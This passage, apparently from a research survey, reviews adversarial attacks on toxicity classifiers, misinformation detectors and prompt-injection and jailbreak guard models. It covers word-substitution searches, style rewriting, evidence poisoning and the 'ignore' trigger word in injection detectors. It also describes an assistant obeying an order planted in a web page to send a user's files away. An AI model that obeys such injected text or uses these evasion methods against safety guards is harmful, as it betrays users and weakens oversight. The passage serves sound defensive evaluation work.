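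The experiment therefore measures how often a rewriting method that starts from insults arrives at other kinds of toxicity, such as threats. The search was not fully separated from these other kinds, because Discover-Adapt drew on PaLM 2's list of common kinds of toxicity, which named threats, racism, sexism, homophobia and many other forms of identity attack. That probably explains why the method reached identity attacks more often than anything else. When PaLM 2 had to find ideas in the comment itself, without the list, only 13.4% of the results counted as identity attacks.

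The published figures also allow a rough test of whether Perspective handles the kinds of toxicity that were set aside badly. If it does, comments of those kinds should have evaded it more often than the rest. With identity attacks set aside, the judge labeled 26.0% of Discover-Adapt's comments as identity attacks, and 5.0% of all its comments both had that label and evaded Perspective. Perspective therefore scored 19% of the supposed identity attacks as safe (5.0 / 26.0), compared with 21.6% of all the comments. With obscenity set aside, the figures are 7% and 32.4%. In all 15 combinations of method and kind, comments of the kind set aside evaded Perspective less often than the method's comments did overall. The counts are small and the judge's labels are noisy, but the results provide no evidence that the search found kinds of toxicity on which Perspective was unusually weak.

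### An experiment on unfamiliar harms

To measure extrapolation, a tester has to leave one kind of harm out of the classifier's training data and then search for examples of that harm. Threats would be a good choice because they are distinctive and rare. Only 224 of the 7,671 toxic comments in the part of CivilComments that Lal and colleagues used are threats, so removing them would leave nearly all the training data intact.

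The tester would train one classifier on all the comments and another on the same comments without threats. Before training the second classifier, people would need to look for threats that the original labellers had missed, since it could learn to recognize threats from even a few examples. A third classifier, trained after removing an equal number of other toxic comments at random, would show whether having less data would by itself change the results.

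The search would then start from real threats and rewrite them to lower each classifier's score, with the same number of attempts against each classifier. People who didn't know the scores would confirm which results were still threats. The made-up figures below illustrate what share of the confirmed threats each classifier might catch.

| Training data | Threats with swearing | Threats without swearing |
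|---|---|---|
| All comments | 85% | 70% |
| Random toxic comments removed | 84% | 69% |
| Threats removed | 80% | 25% |

The column for threats without swearing shows that the classifier trained without threats mostly recognises swearing. A tester who looked only at threats with swearing would wrongly conclude that it had extrapolated well. The test should also include harmless sentences about violence, such as a report of an arrest for making threats, because a classifier that flags every mention of violence would catch the threats too. With 200 confirmed threats for each classifier, the standard error of a gap between 70% and 25% would be less than five points.

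Researchers have already done the first half of this experiment. They withheld some harms from training but did not then search within them. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) describes classifiers that were trained on hate speech against one group and tested on hate speech against others. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) describes a test on Jigsaw's data, with posts about Muslims and white people withheld in one version and posts about women and Black people in another. Some newer work also tests generalization across kinds of harm. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that a model trained only to detect cyber harm also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation.

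No one outside Jigsaw could ever run the experiment on Perspective, because it requires control over the training data. After December, outsiders won't be able to repeat Lal and colleagues' search on it either. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which people will still be able to study, but a search requires scoring new texts.

### Disabling parts of a classifier

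Outsiders can see only Perspective's scores. When a classifier's internals are open, researchers can also look for the parts of the network that an attack exploits. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, did this with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using Jigsaw's human-written comments and the machine-generated statements in ToxiGen. They studied attention heads, components that determine which other words the network draws on as it processes each word. Standard BERT has 144 of them.

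The researchers first attacked each classifier by using gradients to choose word substitutions that would change its classification. They used a similarity measure, not human readers, to check that the text kept its meaning. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 78.6% on the Jigsaw comments and from 84.5% to 2.8% on ToxiGen. They then disabled one head at a time by setting its output to zero. Disabling either of two heads raised accuracy on the attacked Jigsaw comments by 8 to 9 points, with a comparatively small loss on ordinary ones. Disabling another head cut accuracy on ordinary comments by 24 points, so the heads the attack exploited were not the ones the classifier needed most.

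A revised version of the paper reports much larger gains, partly because it measures accuracy only on attacks that had succeeded, so accuracy starts near zero. Disabling one head in RoBERTa recovered about 70 points of accuracy on Jigsaw data and about 30 on ToxiGen. The most important head for BERT on Jigsaw data is in the tenth layer in the revised version, whereas the two most important heads in the original version were in the first two layers. The location of a weakness may therefore depend on the training run or the choice of attacks.

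Most of the Jigsaw gain comes from correcting false alarms, not from catching hidden abuse. Only about a tenth of the successfully attacked comments were toxic, and the rest were harmless comments altered to look toxic. The disabled head appears to contribute mainly to "toxic" verdicts, so disabling it corrects these false alarms but also makes the classifier miss more real toxicity. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points. If the whole loss was among the toxic half, the classifier missed another 10 to 24 of every 100 toxic comments. On Jigsaw's natural mix, where about 8% of comments are toxic, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which would be easy to overlook. Raising the threshold for a "toxic" verdict has the same two effects, so it would be a useful comparison.

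The benefit differed between demographic groups. In the original version, disabling the best head for each group raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements by 51 points for statements about women and 30 for those about Muslims. Some heads seemed to matter only for particular groups, such as Asian and Mexican people. Furniturewala and Zubiaga concluded that the network's structure encodes demographic bias. The differences may be partly chance, since picking the best of 144 heads separately for each group favours heads that did well by luck. Some groups in the revised version also have fewer than 30 examples, and with 30 examples the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about nine points.

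Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried adversarial training, or retraining a classifier on attacked inputs. On Jigsaw data, BERT's accuracy under attack reached 43% after three passes through the training data, then dropped to 11% after the fourth. On ToxiGen, the two classifiers' accuracy was more stable and peaked at 35% and 37%. Disabling a head is quicker and requires no retraining, but the researchers tested the repaired classifiers only on attacks designed for the originals. An attacker would search again using the repaired classifier's gradients, so measuring how much the repair protects requires a new attack of that kind.

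## Misinformation detectors: small edits and reversed verdicts

Furniturewala and Zubiaga relied on a similarity measure to check whether a comment kept its meaning after an attack. This usually works for toxic comments, since an insult tends to remain an insult after a word or two has changed. It is much riskier for misinformation, because changing a single digit can make a true statement false. If the classifier then reverses its verdict, it is correct, and the search has not found a failure.

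### What the classifiers see

Some misinformation detectors receive only the text they judge, such as a news article or a post. Others also receive evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia, and decide whether it supports a claim.

A classifier that is given a claim without evidence can learn only which features tend to accompany falsehood. The sentence "The minister resigned on Tuesday" reads the same whether or not it is true, so the classifier can at best estimate how often similar texts in its training data were false. It may learn that false stories have more exclamation marks, come from certain outlets or concern certain people. Knowledge from earlier training can partly make up for the missing evidence, but not for events that happened after that training. A language model trained on text about Greece may correctly classify the claim that Thessaloniki is the capital as false, and the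 common-knowledge falsehood classifier that Casper and colleagues attacked depended on this kind of knowledge.

Style is a better guide to partisanship than to truth. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites 2018 work in which Potthast and colleagues classified news by style. They could tell hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78, but scored only 0.46 when telling fake news from real news.

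### Four tasks and one score

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. It has four tasks, each with two possible verdicts.

| Task | What the classifier receives | What "not credible" means |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | Journalists rated the outlet as strongly biased |
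| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | The sentence uses a technique such as flag-waving |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and the replies to it | The post has no reliable source |
| Fact-checking | A claim and passages from Wikipedia | The passages refute the claim |

Only the fact-checking label depends on whether a statement is true. A rumour may be confirmed later, and a biased outlet can publish accurate stories.

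The researchers trained four classifiers for each task: a small neural network called a BiLSTM, the language model BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma (2 billion and 7 billion parameters). They then ran eight existing attacks with unlimited queries to each classifier and access to its numerical score.

BODEGA rates each edited text by multiplying three numbers:

score = (1 if the verdict changed, otherwise 0) × semantic similarity × character similarity

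Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and n is the length of the longer text. For example, if a search reverses a verdict by replacing 10 characters in a 100-character sentence, the character similarity is 0.9. If the semantic similarity is 0.8, the score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the verdict had stayed the same, the first factor would be 0, and so would the score. The result for an attack is the average score over all the texts, including those on which it failed.

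One of the attacks, BERT-ATTACK, hides each word in turn to see which ones the verdict depends on, then replaces those with words that BERT rates as likely in that context. One propaganda sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to praise Donald Trump's firmness towards Russia. The BiLSTM classified it as propaganda with 95% confidence. After trying 26 versions, BERT-ATTACK changed "Despite" to "Given", and the confidence fell to 45%. The edited sentence still contains the insulting word "hysteria", so the drop shows a blind spot in the classifier.

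### Success by task and by model size

BERT-ATTACK was the strongest attack on three of the four tasks. Its results, averaged over the four classifiers, were as follows.

| Task | Verdicts reversed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
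| Propaganda | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Rumours | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |

On propaganda, a genetic algorithm did slightly better, reversing 84% of verdicts, but it needed 887 queries per text. Long texts generally take more queries because they have more words to try. Rumours were hardest to attack, perhaps because the replies in a thread contain many separate clues.

These percentages include reversals of verdicts that were already wrong. The propaganda classifiers had F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.68, so they made many errors, and reversing an error produces a correct verdict. Przybyła and colleagues therefore ran a second set of attacks only on non-credible texts that the classifier had caught. If the edited text still deserves its label, a reversal in this set means the classifier now misses a non-credible text.

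In this second set, the researchers compared classifiers by the highest score any attack achieved against each one. A higher score means the classifier was easier to fool.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Gemma 7B was easier to fool than the much smaller BERT on three tasks, by 27% on fact-checking, and much harder to fool on hyperpartisan news. The pattern is weaker in the first set of attacks, where Gemma 7B also held up better than BERT on propaganda. The two models differ in more than size, since the researchers retrained all of BERT but trained only a small number of added parameters for Gemma. The results support the conclusion that a larger and more accurate model is not automatically more robust, but they don't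 show that size makes a classifier less robust.

### When the edit changes the truth

One fact-checking text paired the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986 with a Wikipedia passage giving the same year. BERT-ATTACK changed the year in the claim to 1987, and the classifier correctly changed its verdict from "supported" to "refuted", since the passage now contradicted the claim. BODEGA still counts this as a successful attack, and rates it highly because the edit altered only one character in about 260.

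What a reversal means therefore depends on what the edit did to the text.

| Edit | Change of verdict | What the search has found |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping letters for look-alikes in a false claim | False to true | A blind spot |
| Changing punctuation in the evidence for a true claim | True to false | A spurious trigger |
| Changing the year in a true claim | True to false | A correct verdict |
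| Replacing a word so that the claim makes no sense | Either way | Nothing, since the text has no true label |

The BODEGA team read the 20 highest-scoring edits for each task, all from BERT-ATTACK's search against the BiLSTM. They judged that 82.5% had kept enough of the original meaning for the label to still apply. Most of the failures were in fact-checking, where 5 of the 20 edits changed the meaning substantially, and rumour detection, where 8 of the 20 did. These were the best edits by the automatic score, so the typical edit probably preserved meaning less well. Some edits were clearly harmless, such as one that replaced a comma with a question mark in a fact-checking text's evidence and reversed the verdict on whether Sabbir Khan had directed a film.

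A 2024 competition tested the automatic score more severely. Six teams attacked BODEGA's classifiers and a version of RoBERTa that the organisers had already retrained on attacked texts (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility*). The organisers then took 100 fact-checking edits from each team that had reversed RoBERTa's verdict, and had people judge whether each edit kept the original meaning. The last column below multiplies the share of verdicts reversed by the share of judged edits that kept their meaning.

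| Team | Verdicts reversed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people | Reversed with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

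The two teams with the best automatic scores had the worst results from human readers. TextTrojaners' edits averaged 0.84 on BLEURT and MMU_NLP's averaged 0.78, but people accepted 7% of the first and 96% of the second. The BODEGA team had chosen BLEURT partly because its training covers contradictions, but changing one word in a claim about a date or a place can reverse whether it is true and leave everything else the same. OpenFact's edits often changed these details. SINAI mostly replaced letters with similar-looking characters, which readers hardly noticed, and MMU_NLP combined such swaps with word substitutions.

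The human judgements are also limited, first because the two readers who labelled each edit agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), with a third settling disagreements. That is too little noise to explain the difference between 7% and 99%. More seriously, the readers judged whether an edit changed the claim's meaning, not whether it changed the claim's truth. One of BODEGA's false claims is that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica. If a search changed "Jamaica" to "Japan", the meaning would be different but the claim would still be false, and a classifier that now accepted it would be wrong. The 7% and 11% may therefore understate how many of the reversals were real errors. To find out, people would have to read each edited claim with the edited evidence and decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

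Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, looked more closely at TextTrojaners' method, which tries many combinations of substitutions and keeps the ones that move the score most. Readers had classed 30% of its sampled edits as nonsense, including one that replaced "together" with "pants" in a sentence about Rage Against the Machine no longer being together. Across about 6,500 successful edits, the search introduced "facts" 559 times, "advertisement" 488 times and "nazis" 137 times. These choices are still informative, because a classifier might well have learned to associate such words with one kind of source. Adding each word to otherwise unedited texts, and checking how often it appears under each label in the training data, would show whether it is a spurious trigger. Wallace and colleagues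 confirmed their "nobody" trigger in much the same way.

### Rewriting with a language model

Hundreds of queries per text would attract attention on a real platform. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, limited each attack to 50 queries, in line with estimates that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. Their method, TREPAT, splits a text into fragments and asks a language model to reword each one. One version submits the reworded text unchanged, while the other breaks the rewording into small changes, such as "discontent" to "unease", and tries them in combination until the verdict changes.

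On single sentences, the 50-query limit halved BERT-ATTACK's success against the BERT classifier, from 70% of verdicts reversed to 35%, and the small-change version of TREPAT only matched BERT-ATTACK's BODEGA score. On news articles, which averaged 709 words, BERT-ATTACK failed completely because it hides every word once before making any edit, which used up its queries. The researchers therefore added a version of BERT-ATTACK that skips this step and edits words in random order. The table shows the share of verdicts on news articles that each method reversed.

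| Method | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-ATTACK, random order | 15% | 11% | 28% | 20% |
| TREPAT, small changes | 21% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| TREPAT, whole rewordings | 43% | 30% | 23% | 23% |

The random-order version of BERT-ATTACK shows that much of the gap between BERT-ATTACK and TREPAT came from how BERT-ATTACK uses its queries. Against Gemma 2B, the random-order version reversed more verdicts than either version of TREPAT. The language model's rewordings did help against BERT and the BiLSTM, probably because each query could test many changes at once. With 250 queries, the older kind of search caught up with TREPAT.

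Two linguists compared successful edits by TREPAT with those of the best rival method, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's edit as closer to the original meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. This is a better check than BLEURT, but it is only relative, and the better of two edits may still change which verdict is correct. In one example, the claim was that the American football player Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the original evidence was that the team picked him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT's edit removed the team's name from the evidence, so it would be reasonable for a classifier to no longer label the claim as supported.

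The researchers rewrote news articles using a prompt that asked for a less formal style, because they had found it worked best. But the classifier is meant to recognise the style of partisan outlets, and each article's label describes its outlet rather than its text. If rewriting removes an article's partisan tone, it is also unclear whether "hyperpartisan" is still the right verdict. The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. TREPAT filtered out most of these replacements, but any that remained could have removed the wording that a propaganda detector should flag.

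### Separating style from content

A clearer test of style keeps the facts the same and changes the writing. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite true articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and false ones in the style of CNN. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of news. Llama 2, which they had only asked whether each article was real or fake, had the largest fall in F1, at 38 points. Among detectors trained for the task, the largest fall was 32 points.

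Wu and colleagues then built SheepDog, a detector that learns to ignore style. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each training article once in a sober tone and once in a sensational tone, and trained the classifier to give all three versions the same verdict. The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for SheepDog and an ordinary RoBERTa detector.

| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
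|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes, propaganda) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

SheepDog has a second component, which predicts reasons why an article might be false, but the restyled training articles account for nearly all the improvement. Without them, F1 on the restyled LUN articles was 53.3. SheepDog also did 11 points better than RoBERTa on LUN's original test articles, which come from outlets that do not appear in the training data. RoBERTa had probably learned the house styles of particular outlets, which did not help with new ones.

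The experiment combines two kinds of failure: spurious triggers, where a detector flags a true story because it reads like a tabloid, and blind spots, where it passes a false story that reads like CNN. A single F1 score doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall in performance. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of style from that of machine rewriting, because GPT-3.5 rewrote every article in the restyled test. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* describes work from 2023 in which detectors misclassified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Two more sets of rewrites would separate the effects, with true articles in CNN's style and false ones in the tabloid's. If style is responsible, a detector should do well on these and badly on the rewrites with the styles reversed.

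Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, showed that a detector readily learns style when style predicts the label. They used a language model to give true and false texts different tones or vocabularies in the training data, then reversed the pairing in the test data. BERT's average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 78% to 7% when the planted difference was between simple and complex vocabulary. With only two possible verdicts, 7% is far worse than guessing, which means that BERT had learned to recognise vocabulary almost perfectly and was using it to judge truth. Human checkers found that 91% of the rewritten texts had kept their original truth or falsehood, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the fall.

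Planted differences are a worst case, because real datasets seldom tie style to truth so closely. The researchers also looked for natural differences in Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, by splitting the existing texts so that the link between emotional tone and falsehood in the training set was reversed in the test set. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was 31% accurate, compared with 90% after training on a random selection of the same size. On several other datasets the difference was small. How much a detector relies on tone therefore depends on the dataset, and a builder has to measure it for each one.

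The language models Mistral and Llama 3, which received instructions but no training, stayed within about six points of their original accuracy, and Wan and colleagues describe them as robust. But the models had never seen the planted training data, so they could not have learned the shortcut, and their original accuracy was only 54% and 59%. Wu and colleagues' results show that untrained language models can be very sensitive to style. A more recent paper, *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, examines why language models doubt legitimate entertainment stories and concludes that style is a plausible cause but not yet a sufficient explanation.

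To fix this, Wan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every text before it went to the detector, both in training and in use. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy on the vocabulary test from 7% to 63%. In tests where the planted differences had little effect, it lowered BERT's accuracy by two or three points, possibly because it sometimes altered the facts.

### Detectors that look up evidence

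Using evidence gives a detector a better basis for judgement than style, but it also creates new ways to fail. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) tested detectors that use a language model to find evidence for or against a claim. It placed a headline inside another task, such as a translation request, a text to summarise or a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the system still retrieved the right evidence. There were serious weaknesses when the language model had no additional defences. The claim itself is unchanged, so a false headline that gets through this way exposes a blind spot, which a detector could have even if it judges retrieved evidence perfectly.

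An attacker can also tamper with the evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of poisoning among the newer threats, along with manipulation of the social context around a post. BODEGA's attacks could already edit the Wikipedia passages as well as the claims, on the grounds that Wikipedia itself contains vandalism and hoax articles. If someone changes a film's date in the passage and the detector accepts a claim with the same wrong date, the detector has compared the two correctly. The error comes from relying on the altered passage, and retraining the classifier on such examples could teach it to disregard good evidence. A tester should therefore record separately whether the evidence was accurate, whether the system found it, and whether the classifier drew the right conclusion from it.

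## Guard models for jailbreaks and prompt injection

The evidence that a system retrieves can contain instructions as well as false facts. For example, an AI assistant reading a web page may obey an order planted there to send the user's files to a stranger. Prompt injection uses such text to override the developer's or user's instructions to the model. It differs from a jailbreak because an injected order may look ordinary. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is dangerous when it comes from a stranger's web page, even though it would be harmless coming from the user.

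Some guard models detect harmful content, and others detect attempts to take control of a model. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. Meta's Llama Guard checks prompts and replies against a list of harms, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also checks both. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers 13 types of risk, including misinformation and privacy, and also detects refusals. These three are content guards, built by retraining language models that mostly have billions of parameters. Meta's Prompt Guard is an injection detector that also detects jailbreaks. Injection detectors are usually far smaller than content guards, so they can check every input quickly.

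### Trigger words in injection detectors

Many injections tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a detector can do well in training by reacting to the word "ignore". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a user asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. A leading open detector from ProtectAI classified the question as an injection.

To find other likely triggers, Li and Liu ranked the words in a collection of injections from most to least frequent, did the same for ordinary requests, and compared each word's two ranks:

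Δr(w) = rank in ordinary requests − rank in injections

Suppose "ignore" is the 5,000th most common word in ordinary requests and the 40th in injections. Its score is the difference, 4,960, while a word like "the" scores about 0. Rare words can also score highly. One that ranks 20,000th in ordinary requests and 14,000th in injections scores 6,000, although it hardly appears in either. Li and Liu therefore had GPT-4o-mini remove irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 words.

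GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. After a manual check, these sentences became the NotInject test. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each model classified correctly, including Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, before and after they repaired it.

| Model | NotInject | Other harmless inputs | Attacks |
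|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 5.6 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard before repair | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| InjecGuard after repair | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that flags nothing scores 100% and one that flags everything scores 0%, but Li and Liu compare the scores with 50%, which they call random guessing. Prompt Guard got only 3 of 339 sentences right, but it also flagged 73% of the other harmless inputs, so it would probably have done badly even without trigger words. Llama Guard 3 did almost perfectly because it is a content guard and rarely flags injections.

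ProtectAI's detector provides the best evidence of spurious triggers, since its accuracy on harmless inputs fell from 86% to 57% when they contained the suspect words. But the two sets of inputs also differ in other ways, so minimal pairs, such as asking whether one can "ignore" or "skip" a warning, would be more convincing. The test also leaves out triggers nobody would suspect, because the raters kept words that looked typical of attacks. They would probably have discarded something like the "#" that raised OpenAI's hate score.

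### Repairing InjecGuard

Li and Liu trained InjecGuard on 20 public datasets, then added 435 injections in formats such as emails, tables and computer code. These additions made up only 0.6% of the training data, but the share of attacks the model caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, while its accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.2% to 64.3%. The added injections may have strengthened the link between certain words and attacks without providing harmless examples of the same words, though some of the change could be chance variation between training runs.

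Li and Liu searched for the detector's triggers by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged was a possible trigger. Christian and colleagues ran a similar exhaustive search on reward models, and both searches miss triggers that need more than one token. Li and Liu then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included.

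NotInject accuracy rose by 23 points and the detector caught slightly more attacks than before, so the harmless sentences did more than make it lenient. An existing method for discouraging shortcuts reached almost the same NotInject accuracy, 86.7%, but the share of attacks caught fell to 65.5%.

The 23 points probably overstate the improvement. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences, using the same prompt, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences. On other harmless inputs, accuracy rose by only 4 points, to 85.7%. At that rate, a service that received 1,000 injections among a million messages would flag about 770 of them, along with about 142,000 harmless messages. Real traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless test inputs include prompts written to resemble attacks. But the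 false alarm rate would have to be far lower for the detector to block messages by itself.

InjecGuard did badly in a later test, Kholkar and Ahuja's *CAPTURE* (2025), but the most likely explanation is that the test mixed up its labels, not that the repair failed. The test tried detectors on requests to six kinds of assistant, including ones for travel and shopping. For five of the six, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless requests, so reversing its verdicts would make it almost perfect for those five. The results for Fmops also suggest a labeling error, since it flagged nothing in this test but flagged most inputs of every kind in Li and Liu's.

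The results for ProtectAI's detector are more believable. It flagged 27% of harmless requests containing trigger words when the requests were for a Python programming assistant, and 82% when they were for a travel assistant. The effect of a trigger word therefore seems to depend heavily on the text around it.

### Trigger words in content guards

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (September 2026) reported NotInject results for eight content guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows how many harmless sentences each guard flagged, out of 113 per column.

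| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard (Nvidia) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3's single error matches the 99.7% that Li and Liu reported. Content guards make fewer errors here than injection detectors mainly because they check for harmful subjects, and the word "ignore" does not suggest one.

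Granite Guardian's increase of nearly 9 points has a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sentences with three trigger words are not the same sentences as those with one, and they may be odder in other ways. Adding the words one at a time to the same sentence would show how much each contributes.

A score of zero on 113 sentences is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.6%, and a guard can achieve it by flagging very little. On six datasets that contain harmful text, ShieldGemma's average F1 score was between 35% and 75%, depending on model size, compared with 85% for LLaDA-Guard.

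LLaDA-Guard reaches its verdicts in an unusual way. Most guards read a text and output "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and estimates how probable they are, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

and it flags the text if the score is above zero. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model less dependent on single words, because every word contributes. For instance, if "ignore" is about seven times as likely in unsafe text, it adds 2 to the score. Ten other words that each subtract 0.3 would bring the total to −1, and the text would pass.

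To test the scoring method, the researchers also had the same trained model output its verdict directly. The usual scoring did better on all five datasets in that comparison. The researchers did not report the direct version's results on NotInject, so the zeros may come more from the training data or the underlying model than from the scoring method.

Another of their experiments showed a larger problem, that an unsafe prompt can make a guard flag a harmless reply. They attached each of 250 harmless replies first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the reply. The unsafe prompt raised the share of replies flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging replies, showed no increase. Lee and colleagues' search probably exploited the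 same weakness when a hate speech classifier gave high scores to polite refusals. A red team that used Qwen3Guard to score replies could easily count harmless ones as harmful too.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models in November 2025. The study excluded commercial systems, including Anthropic's classifiers, because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

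Young gives the gap as 57.2 points, which is the difference between the new prompts and the public ones, where Qwen3Guard scored 91.0%. The overall figure combines the two groups:

(1,300 × 91.0% + 145 × 33.8%) / 1,445 = 85.3%

However, the groups have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts, which distorts the comparison. Young's totals imply that 500 of the public prompts (38%) and 10 of the new ones (7%) are harmless. A guard that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, and would appear to generalize badly even though it treated them all the same way.

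The published totals allow a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard classified 49 new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of these were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. The last two columns below show results calculated the same way for five of the guards.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
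| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three guards that did best on public prompts did much worse on new ones. Llama Guard 3 did not, and its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mixtures of prompts in the two groups. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 because it had the smallest gap between public and new prompts. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both groups, but it also flagged a third of the harmless ones, so its consistency is little reason to recommend it.

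Young suggests that the drop may be due to test contamination, meaning that the guard's training data included the test prompts. This is possible because the public collections were available before Qwen3Guard's release, but Young acknowledges that it is unproven. Alternatively, the guard may have overfitted to the style of public jailbreaks without having seen these particular ones. The new prompts may also be harder. Public prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones present it as business or research. Across all ten guards, 97% of verdicts on the business prompts were wrong.

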